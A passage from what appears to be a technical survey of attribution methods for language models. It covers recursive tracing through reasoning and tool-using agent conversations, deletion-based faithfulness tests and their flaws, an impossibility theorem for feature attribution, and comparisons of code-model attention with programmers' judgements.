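where $w_i$ is the weight of position $i$. The vector $v_jW_O$ is the same for every position in the span, so the program computes it once and only has to add up attention weights. The price is some loss of detail. If a word pushes two positions in opposite directions, for example, the effects can cancel in the total.

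FlashTrace first explains the answer. It then uses the credit that each reasoning token received as that token's weight $w_i$ and explains the reasoning as a second span. If a fraction $\rho_0$ of the credit went to the reasoning, the prompt scores after this one extra hop are

$$w_{\text{prompt}}=w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}}+\rho_0\,w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}}$$

With the table above, one hop gives 0.3 to P3 and 0.28 to P2, but nothing to P1, because reaching P1 takes a second hop. Pan and colleagues used a single hop in their experiments and report that it was usually enough. Real attributions spread some credit over many earlier tokens, so one hop will often reach more of the prompt than in this example.

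FlashTrace explained 5,000 generated tokens in under 20 seconds on a machine with five 80-gigabyte graphics processors. Information Flow Routes, the fastest alternative, took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MorehopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the other version took 11.2, but FlashTrace's ranking was about 10% worse, with a deletion score of 0.128 compared with 0.116.

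The accuracy results depend on how the test is set up. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens in its top 10%, and Information Flow Routes ranked 14% to 25%. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this task but explained only the answer tokens, ranked only words from the passage, and allowed longer lists for the longest chains. Information Flow Routes then found 79% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace 77%, even with three hops. So finding the evidence in this version of the task did not require recursion.

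FlashTrace also works on code. Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve 133 Python exercises and traced its solutions back to the request and the existing files. The deletion score was 0.013 for FlashTrace and about 0.71 for Information Flow Routes. On the other tasks with the same model, the two methods were within 0.05 of each other, so this gap needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

### Which reasoning tokens carry the flow

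FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, looks for the reasoning tokens that connect the question to the answer. Its graph uses attention weights averaged over heads and over the middle layers. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight that token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$. The method first calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

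$$h(\text{answer})=1,\qquad h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

With the weights in the table, $h$ is 0.42 for P1, 0.28 for P2 and 0.3 for P3, exactly as in CAGE, since both add up products over the same routes. FlowTracer then rescales the connections out of each token:

$$W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The rescaled weights out of a token sum to one, so whatever flows in also flows out, and routes that never reach the answer get no flow. Unlike attention flow, FlowTracer doesn't solve a maximum-flow problem, despite its name. Every prompt token starts with an equal amount of flow, so the resulting amounts are suited to ranking reasoning tokens but not prompt words. If each sentence in the example starts with a third, G1 carries one third and G2 carries two thirds.

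Dong and colleagues tested the ranking on grade-school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let the model write its solution again:

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Right became wrong, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The high-flow tokens clearly matter to the model's computation, but they are mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. They may therefore show where the model gathers information more than which facts it used.

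FlowTracer is mainly intended for training. The standard reinforcement-learning method GRPO gives every token in a response the same reward signal. Dong and colleagues multiplied the signal by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. With a context of about 1,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. Choosing tokens by their highest attention scores gave 41.3%, about two points less than tracing the flow. With 8,000 tokens, the gain over GRPO was 2.2 points. Two Llama models improved by 1.1 to 1.4 points, from averages below 8%. The extra step took 2.1% to 4.5% of the training time.

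Better training is only indirect evidence that the attribution is right. In a further test on Qwen3-4B, the full method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 39.4%, but selecting only among punctuation and similar tokens still raised it to 38.8%. The method was also sensitive to its settings, and accuracy fell to 33.3% with a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.5. Dong and colleagues say that attention does not fully explain reasoning, and that their method needs an answer in a known place, such as a box at the end of a solution.

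### Does influence multiply along a route?

CAGE, FlashTrace and FlowTracer all assume that credit can be multiplied along a chain of steps. If 60% of the credit for G2 goes to G1, and all of the credit for G1 goes to P1, then P1 gets 60% of the credit for G2. This is correct only if the part of G1 that G2 used is the part that came from P1. Suppose G2 began with "Next," because G1 was the first step. Some of G1's influence on G2 would then concern the order of the steps and not the number of boxes, but multiplying would still pass the credit for it on to P1. ALTI and rollout lose information in the same way when they multiply tables of token-to-token scores across layers.

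For this reason, it is hard to interpret an example from Walker and Ewetz in which a model had to list three of five facts. CAGE attributed the second and third facts on the model's list partly to the prompt sentence behind the first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model kept track of what it had already listed. They may be right, but the score would look the same if the model had used the first item only as a guide to formatting.

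Removing negative scores and rescaling the rest causes further distortions. A sentence that makes a step less likely gets no credit for that effect, and a predictable word passes on as much credit as a crucial number. These rules are used because values can grow enormously or flip sign when multiplied over many steps. The rules helped in one test, where the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both, 0.212 without rescaling and 0.214 without either. But with an attention-based method, dropping the rescaling slightly improved the score, from 0.351 to 0.346. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction and do not present it as the model's internal computation.

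Errors also build up along long routes, as they do in attribution graphs.

However, leaving routes out can be worse. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTrace, a method for models that read images and text. VTrace adds up every route but multiplies a route of $\tau$ steps by $\gamma^\tau$, so the user can choose how much long routes count. In one example, where the evidence was an officer's cap, direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches, following the strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all routes ranked it 2nd. On the MMStar benchmark, VTrace's deletion score was 0.180, compared with 0.204 for FlashTrace and 0.226 for FlowTracer. VTrace also changes how it compares images with text, so this result can't be attributed to the routes alone. Multiplying along routes seems useful for finding evidence that direct scores miss, but the resulting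 percentages are not measured effects.

### Explaining a fixed response or a new one

If someone changes "3 boxes" to "6 boxes" but leaves the model's first two steps in place, the model would almost certainly still write 14 after "7 × 2 =". If the model started again from the new prompt, it would write 24, 19 and finally 38. The number of boxes therefore has almost no effect on the last step when the earlier steps are fixed, but it determines the answer when the model generates every step again.

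In symbols, if $r$ is the reasoning and $y$ is the answer, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

The prompt $x$ affects both factors. An attribution for the answer tokens with the reasoning held fixed captures only the second.

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the response fixed but explains the log-probability of all of it, including the reasoning. It credits P1 for making "12" likely in the first step, without multiplying along routes. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-text token replaces each token under study. It then divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens as positive and negative scores.

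To divide the difference, DeltaTrace works backward through the network as a gradient does, but uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at one point. Where the model multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight $a$ and a value $v$, it uses their averages over both runs:

$$\Delta(av)=\bar a\,\Delta v+\bar v\,\Delta a$$

If the attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the value from 1 to 4, their product rises by 3.4. The method credits the value with $0.55\times3=1.65$ of this increase and the weight with $2.5\times0.7=1.75$. It therefore credits changes in where a head attends, which methods that freeze attention do not, and the token scores add up to the measured change. Treating the two factors equally is still a convention. With a reference of zero, the method divides $2\times3\times4$ in the same way as AttnLRP, and the result again depends on the order of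 multiplication.

The same approach works for the linear attention layers in some recent models. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, includes Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each position with every earlier one. At every token, one gate controls how much of the old memory remains and another controls how much new content the layer writes. DeltaTrace sends credit backward through these updates to the tokens that supplied the content or influenced the gates.

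The table gives deletion scores for Qwen3-8B on some of the 13 tasks. Lower is better.

| Task | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values of 2 keys | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Follow variable assignments (2 steps) | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| HotpotQA | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
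| MorehopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks and lost on the other three, which ask for the values of several keys. On Qwen3.5-9B, it beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13. It took about as long as FlashTrace with one hop (11.4 seconds compared with 12.2) and used slightly less memory.

The test suits DeltaTrace particularly well. Like DeltaTrace, it replaces tokens with the end-of-text token and measures the probability of a fixed response, so its first and last runs are the two that DeltaTrace compares. The results show that direct effects on the whole response can rank prompt tokens well without recursion, but they don't show which words decided the answer. For example, the instruction "show your steps" could get a high score because it would make the written reasoning much more likely, even if the model would also have answered 14 without it.

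The tests of CAGE and FlashTrace also measure the probability of the original text, as does ContextCite. To find out why a model gave one answer rather than another, researchers have to change the prompt and let the model generate a new answer, preferably several times if it samples its output at random. Dong and colleagues' blocking experiment did let the model generate new text, but it tested tokens in the reasoning rather than words in the prompt.

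### Tracing conversations with tools

An agent's conversation divides naturally into messages from the user, the model and tools. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline assistant told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution pointed to the previous message, a cancellation record that didn't mention insurance. The claim actually came from the customer's stated health reason and a booking record the assistant had looked up much earlier.

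Tokengeist finds such sources by repeating the attribution turn by turn:

1. It scores every earlier sentence with an existing method and gives each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. It keeps the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there. If it came from the model, the method explains that turn next.
4. If it came from a tool, the trace moves to the model's request that called the tool and continues from there.

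Finally, the method removes any connection whose score is below 85% of the highest score from the same turn. It doesn't multiply scores along the route, so the result shows which sources contributed but doesn't divide credit among them.

To test it, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. For the customer-service conversations from TauBench, they measured the share of original sources each method found. With two attention-based scoring methods, this share rose from 18% to 87%, averaged over four open models. Tracing more steps returns more turns, which helps this measure, but a score that also penalises wrong connections improved by 23 to 44 percentage points across the two datasets. The fixed link from a tool's result to the request added at most 4 points to the share of TauBench sources found, so most of the increase in that share came from repeating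 the attribution.

However, the result is weaker evidence of what happened inside the model. GPT-4.1 had written the TauBench conversations, and the open models only read them afterwards. Replacing attention with simple similarity of meaning still raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77%. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the assistant's turns itself, the share rose from 31% to 89%, though only on the 398 statements whose sources survived the rewriting. Language models also produced the correct answers, and people reviewed a sample of 100 and settled the 1.1% of cases with the most disagreement. Tokengeist is therefore best suited to finding where a statement's information came from, which is often what someone checking an agent needs.

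Tang and colleagues put the worst-case number of attribution calls at $k^d$, or 6,561 with the default three branches ($k$) and eight levels ($d$). But the method explains each turn only once, so a conversation of 27 turns, the average in TauBench, needs at most 27 calls.

### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

Another way to handle a long output is to find the token where it first went wrong. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. It uses AttnLRP to divide the difference between the logit of the wrong token and the logit of a better one among the input tokens.

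Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each response, and people checked the proposals. The better token had to put the response back on course when it replaced the wrong one. The model also had to prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1. These conditions make the comparison more relevant to why the model failed, because the chosen token is a point where a different choice would have led to a correct result. They also exclude most failures:

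| Benchmark | Failures | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (Python code) | 270 | 19.6% |

About 196 of the 926 failures were usable. Tan and colleagues judged that the scores for input words were enough to identify a likely cause for most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In one IFEval case, the prompt banned commas, but the smallest model wrote one anyway. The word "commas" should have counted against the comma, as it did in a larger model, but it did not. In an EvalPlus case, the model began a loop with `range(a` instead of `range(min(`, and the scores showed that an earlier "(a" in the prompt had pushed it towards the error.

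The most common diagnosis was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. That diagnosis depends on a person's view of which words should matter, and two of the authors checked the diagnoses. Masking provided some more direct evidence, because masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough on average to make the model abandon the wrong token.

The method did worst on mathematics. Tracing relevance through the layers still left many MATH failures unexplained. In one, the model had calculated $(1.0175)^{20}$ as far as "1.4" and wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The input words can't show how the model got the digit wrong, and the graphs, with one node per token and layer, were too coarse to follow the arithmetic. The method also can't explain an error that builds up over several steps, because there may be no single token whose replacement would fix it.

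## How attribution methods are tested, and what the tests show

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary prediction, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. Some tests compare a method's scores with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout this way, and You and colleagues tested relevance propagation. This comparison shows only how well a method predicts the effect of removing a single word. Most tests remove many words and check whether the output changes as the scores suggest. Others use tasks where researchers know beforehand which words should matter.

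### Deletion curves

Bach and colleagues, who introduced relevance propagation, ran early deletion tests on images, often called pixel flipping. In 2018, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko tested their image method, RISE, with two curves that many later studies adopted. The deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as the test removes pixels, starting with the most important. The insertion curve tracks that probability as the test adds pixels to a blank or blurred image in the same order. The area under each curve is its score.

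The same test works with tokens. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 after "the key to the cabinets". One attribution ranks "key" first and "cabinets" last, another does the reverse, and both put the three small words in between. Blanking the tokens in each order might give these probabilities:

| Tokens blanked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Key" first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
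| "Cabinets" first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Each step covers a fifth of the text, so if we join the points with straight lines, the areas are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{key first:}\quad&0.2\left(\tfrac{0.8}{2}+0.3+0.3+0.3+0.3+\tfrac{0.4}{2}\right)=0.36\\ \text{cabinets first:}\quad&0.2\left(\tfrac{0.8}{2}+0.9+0.9+0.9+0.9+\tfrac{0.4}{2}\right)=0.84\end{aligned}$$

A lower area is better. Some studies report the average fall in probability instead, and then a higher number is better.

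The RISE score depends only on how an attribution ranks the tokens. An attribution that gives "key" 90% of the credit gets the same score as one that gives it 30%, if both rank the tokens in the same order. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), a later measure for images, also uses the sizes of the attribution scores. It adds a penalty when the share of credit removed so far differs from the share of the output lost.

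For text, DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark (2020) popularised two related measures. If $R$ is the set of highest-ranked tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F(x)-F(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=F(x)-F(R)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should preserve it. In the example, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is −0.1 when $R$ contains only "key", and the two values swap when it contains only "cabinets".

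The two measures can disagree when a text contains the same evidence more than once. In "this key to the cabinets", "key" alone may be sufficient to predict a singular verb, but removing it changes little because "this" is also singular.

### Why deletion can mislead

Deletion tests leave text unlike the training data, and their results also depend on what replaces the deleted tokens. Researchers have used mask tokens, zero vectors and end-of-text tokens, or cut words out without replacing them, and each choice can produce a different curve. A test also favours attribution methods that use the same replacement, such as DeltaTrace when the replacement is the end-of-text token.

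Zhao and Shan tried to make the damage less abrupt when they tested ReAGent. Their soft version of the test treats each score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$, and replaces the other tokens' embeddings with zeros. It then measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens have moved. If $\Delta_0$ is the movement when every token is blank,

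$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is the movement when the test keeps tokens with probability $s_i$, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is the movement when it removes them with that probability. Higher is better for both.

In January 2026, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* pointed out a flaw in this test. The test keeps more words for methods that give higher scores on average, and keeping more words tends to preserve the output whichever they are. With Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words for random scores and 8 for Value Zeroing. Random scores had the second-best soft sufficiency of eight methods.

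The study's protocol gives every method the same expected amount of text. It raises the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 lowers their average from 0.5 to about 0.3 without changing their order. The protocol repeats the test for targets from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the resulting curve. This changed the ranking on the IMDb reviews considerably:

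| Method | Words kept in original test | Original soft sufficiency | Controlled soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient×Input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

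The two lowest methods became the two highest, and random scores fell to last place.

The removal half of the test still gives odd results. On the same reviews, random scores did better on controlled comprehensiveness than five of the eight real methods. With Mistral-7B on the short reviews in SST-2, random scores did better than all eight. Controlling the amount of text therefore removes one source of error, but it doesn't make the blanked inputs more natural.

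Grad-ELLM, the study's own method, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama, it would have come fourth without BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions where the score reached 2.4 because removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them. The researchers also used these same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, which gave it a further advantage.

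Another version of the protocol reuses the attention weights from the original run, so blanking a word removes its content without changing where the heads attend. This suits methods that freeze attention, but the study didn't try it on ALTI-Logit, DecompX or LRP.

### The subject-verb benchmark

Tests with known answers avoid damaged inputs. Bastings and colleagues created their answers by planting shortcuts in the training data, while Arras and colleagues used grammar, which allowed them to test existing models without retraining. (For code, known bugs can serve a similar purpose.)

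Their benchmark uses natural sentences from Linzen and colleagues' dataset. A parser identified the subject of each verb, and the researchers discarded invalid and trivial examples, leaving about 29,000. Each attribution explains the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

An earlier benchmark, built to test ALTI-Logit, treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the new one, so errors in a benchmark's answers can affect scores as much as the choice of method does.

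Suppose an attribution gives the five words of "the key to the cabinets" scores of 1, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The benchmark has four measures:

- **Pointing game:** whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. Here it is, so the result is 1.
- **Reciprocal rank:** one divided by the subject's rank. "Key" ranks first and gets 1, whereas second place would get 0.5.
- **Relevance mass:** the subject's share of all positive scores, which is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.
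- **Per-token accuracy:** the share of tokens with the expected sign, if only the subject should be positive. Only "key" and "cabinets" meet this condition, so the result is 0.4.

The table shows the pointing-game results. Arras and colleagues didn't adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, and their "LRP" is the version called CP-LRP in the table.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
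|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

The best method depends on the model family. The plain gradient matched AttnLRP on BERT base but barely beat random scores on Llama. ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2 but not on Llama, where it also gave a high score to the special token that starts the text. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the model families share most of their components.

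Which method does better also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit found the subject more often than CP-LRP, but CP-LRP gave it a larger share of the positive credit (36.7% compared with 34.2%). No method gave the subject more than 41% of the positive credit on any model, though credit for other words isn't necessarily a mistake.

Per-token accuracy was a poor measure. Random attribution scores had an accuracy of 0.50, and every method except Gradient×Input did clearly worse. The plain gradient is never negative, so only the subject's own tokens could count as correct, and its accuracy on BERT was only 0.04. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure's assumption about signs was wrong.

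### Ten rankings on Llama-3.1-8B

Jantsch and colleagues tested their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), against eight other methods and random rankings. Their test replaces tokens' embeddings with zero vectors. Recovery is the correct token's average probability with only the top-ranked tokens left, and disruption is its average probability without them. The combined score is recovery minus disruption.

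The factual prompts came from the Known 1000 dataset, and the questions about paragraphs came from SQuAD. For SQuAD and IMDb, the test removed words only from the paragraph or review and left the instructions intact.

| Method | Factual prompts | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
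| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient×Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |

LTP came first on all three datasets, but the ranking of the other methods varied. Rollout was worse than random on factual prompts and much better than random on SQuAD, while the plain gradient showed the opposite pattern. Averaging attention weights came within 2.4 points of LTP on SQuAD, perhaps because the answer is a short span in the paragraph that the model can find and copy. LTP's lead was much larger on IMDb, where many words contribute to the judgement.

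On factual prompts, LTP had a better combined score than last-layer attention because its recovery was higher (33.9 compared with 24.8). Last-layer attention was slightly better at disruption (5.3 compared with 5.8, where lower is better).

Jantsch and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves and reported a single run. The table also omits AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP.

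They also report that tests on other models reproduced the same ordering, but their results contain exceptions. DePass beat LTP on factual prompts with Qwen3-4B, by 20.5 to 15.8, and averaged attention beat LTP on IMDb with Llama-2-7B, by 31.9 to 26.3. Integrated Gradients came second on factual prompts with Mistral-7B but scored close to random with Qwen3-4B. A method that did well on one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

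### The impossibility theorem

More testing can't solve every problem, because some questions have answers that the scores don't contain. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one input feature moved within a certain range of its current value. It makes three assumptions:

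1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model simply adds up separate effects of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.
2. The baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
3. The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for piecewise-linear behaviour.

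A positive score doesn't show that increasing the input would increase the output. Suppose a model has a single input of 3 with a baseline of 0, and its output is 2 at the input and 1 at the baseline. Completeness requires the score to be 1, whether the output rises steadily and is still rising at 3, or rises to 5 and is falling by the time the input reaches 3.

The theorem extends this to any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. If the user relies only on the scores,

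$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The guarantee must hold for every model in the class, so the theorem doesn't prove that the scores are useless for a typical trained network.

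Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments included no text or transformers.

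The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, doesn't make a method's scores informative about nearby changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. A gradient still correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and the theorem doesn't apply to a question about replacing a word with the baseline itself, because the second assumption then fails. Even for that question, interactions can make a score misleading, as with the +0.5 that "good" received in "not good".

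Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a related conclusion for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Knowing that a model is simple can therefore make its attributions more informative, but nobody has comparable guarantees for a large language model.

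Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to define the question more narrowly and then run the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and knows that the output's slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ runs, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and has

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

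With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. With ten features, a sensitivity above 90% would take about 20,000 runs.

Questions about text are often easier to test. A user can find out whether a model's choice of "is" depends on "key" being singular by changing the word to "keys" and running the model again. When a long prompt has thousands of possible edits, the user can use an attribution to choose which to try first, and a deletion test gives some indication of how good those choices are.

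## Do attributions of code models match programmers and known bugs?

Researchers have compared attributions of code models with the words programmers mark as important in a task description, the code that eye trackers show programmers reading, and the known locations of bugs. Agreement makes an attribution plausible but not necessarily faithful.

### Attention to names and structure

In *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022) examined CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a similar model also trained on the flow of data between variables. The models wrote documentation for Java and Python methods, fixed buggy Java code and translated Java into C#. The researchers measured how much attention each output token gave to seven types of input token. Because some types are much more common than others, they calculated the attention per token and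 rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

By this measure, the method's own name ranked highest in the documentation task, at 39% to 54%. In translation, method calls, type names and language keywords together got 51%. Bug fixing fell between the two. This pattern fits the tasks, since a method's name often describes what it does, while a translation has to reproduce the code's structure.

However, scores per token exaggerate the share of attention that names received. Multiplying each token type's score by its number of tokens shows that the method name received only about 7% of CodeBERT's total attention when the model documented Java. About 47% went to the remaining category, which includes punctuation and constants.

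Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues also examined failures, which they defined as poor outputs for inputs that should have been easy. In translation, the share for structural tokens was about 8 percentage points lower in these cases than in the whole test set. In documentation, the share for names was 0.7 to 3.2 points lower, and in bug fixing the shares hardly changed. They conclude that the models do badly when they give too little attention to the type of token that matters for the task.

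Two of their other results weaken this conclusion. Methods with fewer than 20 tokens made up about half of the translation failures, and attention may be distributed differently in such short methods even when the translation succeeds. GraphCodeBERT also generated much worse Java documentation than CodeBERT (5.3 against 17.7 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text), even though a slightly larger share of its attention went to names.

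Zhang, Li and Jin (2022), in *What does Transformer learn about source code?*, used attention to look for relations between tokens. For each pair of tokens in layer $l$, they take the largest attention weight given by any head:

$$S_{ij}^{l}=\max_h a_{ij}^{h,l}$$

They then keep the maximum spanning tree, which connects all the tokens without loops and has the largest total weight. The resulting aggregated attention graph labels each connection with the head that supplied it. CodeBERT's early layers mostly connected neighbouring tokens, while its last layer also connected distant but related ones, such as `def` and `return`. Training CodeBERT to summarise Python raised the number of these `def`–`return` connections in 1,000 programs from 9 to 122.

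To test the attention graphs, Zhang and colleagues gave them to another model that finds and repairs misused variables. This model succeeded on 78.2% of the bugs with graphs designed by hand and on 72.1% with only connections between adjacent tokens. Adding the attention graphs to the adjacent-token connections raised success from 72.1% to 77.3% with CodeBERT and 77.8% with GraphCodeBERT. Attention weights therefore contain information about program structure that another model can use. The test doesn't show that CodeBERT relied on this information for its own output. It also didn't include a comparison with a graph that had the same number of random connections.

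### Words that programmers marked

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 1,138 short Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Two programmers marked the words they considered essential in each description, which named data types, operations, conditions or properties such as "first" and "every". On average, they marked 7 of a description's 29.6 words. A third programmer independently marked 164 of the tasks, and the agreement was 0.64 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect).

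Kou and colleagues compared these words with attributions for GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. They used twelve methods:

- **Attention (six methods).** These add up the attention weights in the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model reads the description or while it writes the code.
- **Gradients (four methods).** These are the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, for the same two stages.
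- **Perturbation (two methods).** One is SHAP with 50 altered prompts. The other replaces each word with BERT's best guess and measures how much the generated code changes.

Only the perturbation methods could be used on GPT-4, since OpenAI does not give users access to the model's internal values. The table shows how well each method's highest-scoring tokens matched the marked words, as an F1 score averaged over the five open models. For attention and gradients, it shows scores from the writing stage, which were at least as high as those from the reading stage.

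| Method | Top 5 tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT replacement | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Gradient×Input | 38.3% | 47.9% |
| Gradient | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| Attention, all layers | 33.2% | 46.4% |
| Attention, last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% |
| Attention, first layer | 26.9% | 43.4% |

For a description of average length, randomly chosen words would score about 20% in the first column and 28% in the second, and a perfect ranking would score over 80% in both. The methods therefore found some of the words that programmers marked but missed many others. Kou and colleagues call this a consistent misalignment and also report it for the top 20 tokens, where the best average was 52%. But with only 7 marked words, even a list of 20 that included all of them would score about 52%, so the top-20 result isn't evidence of misalignment.

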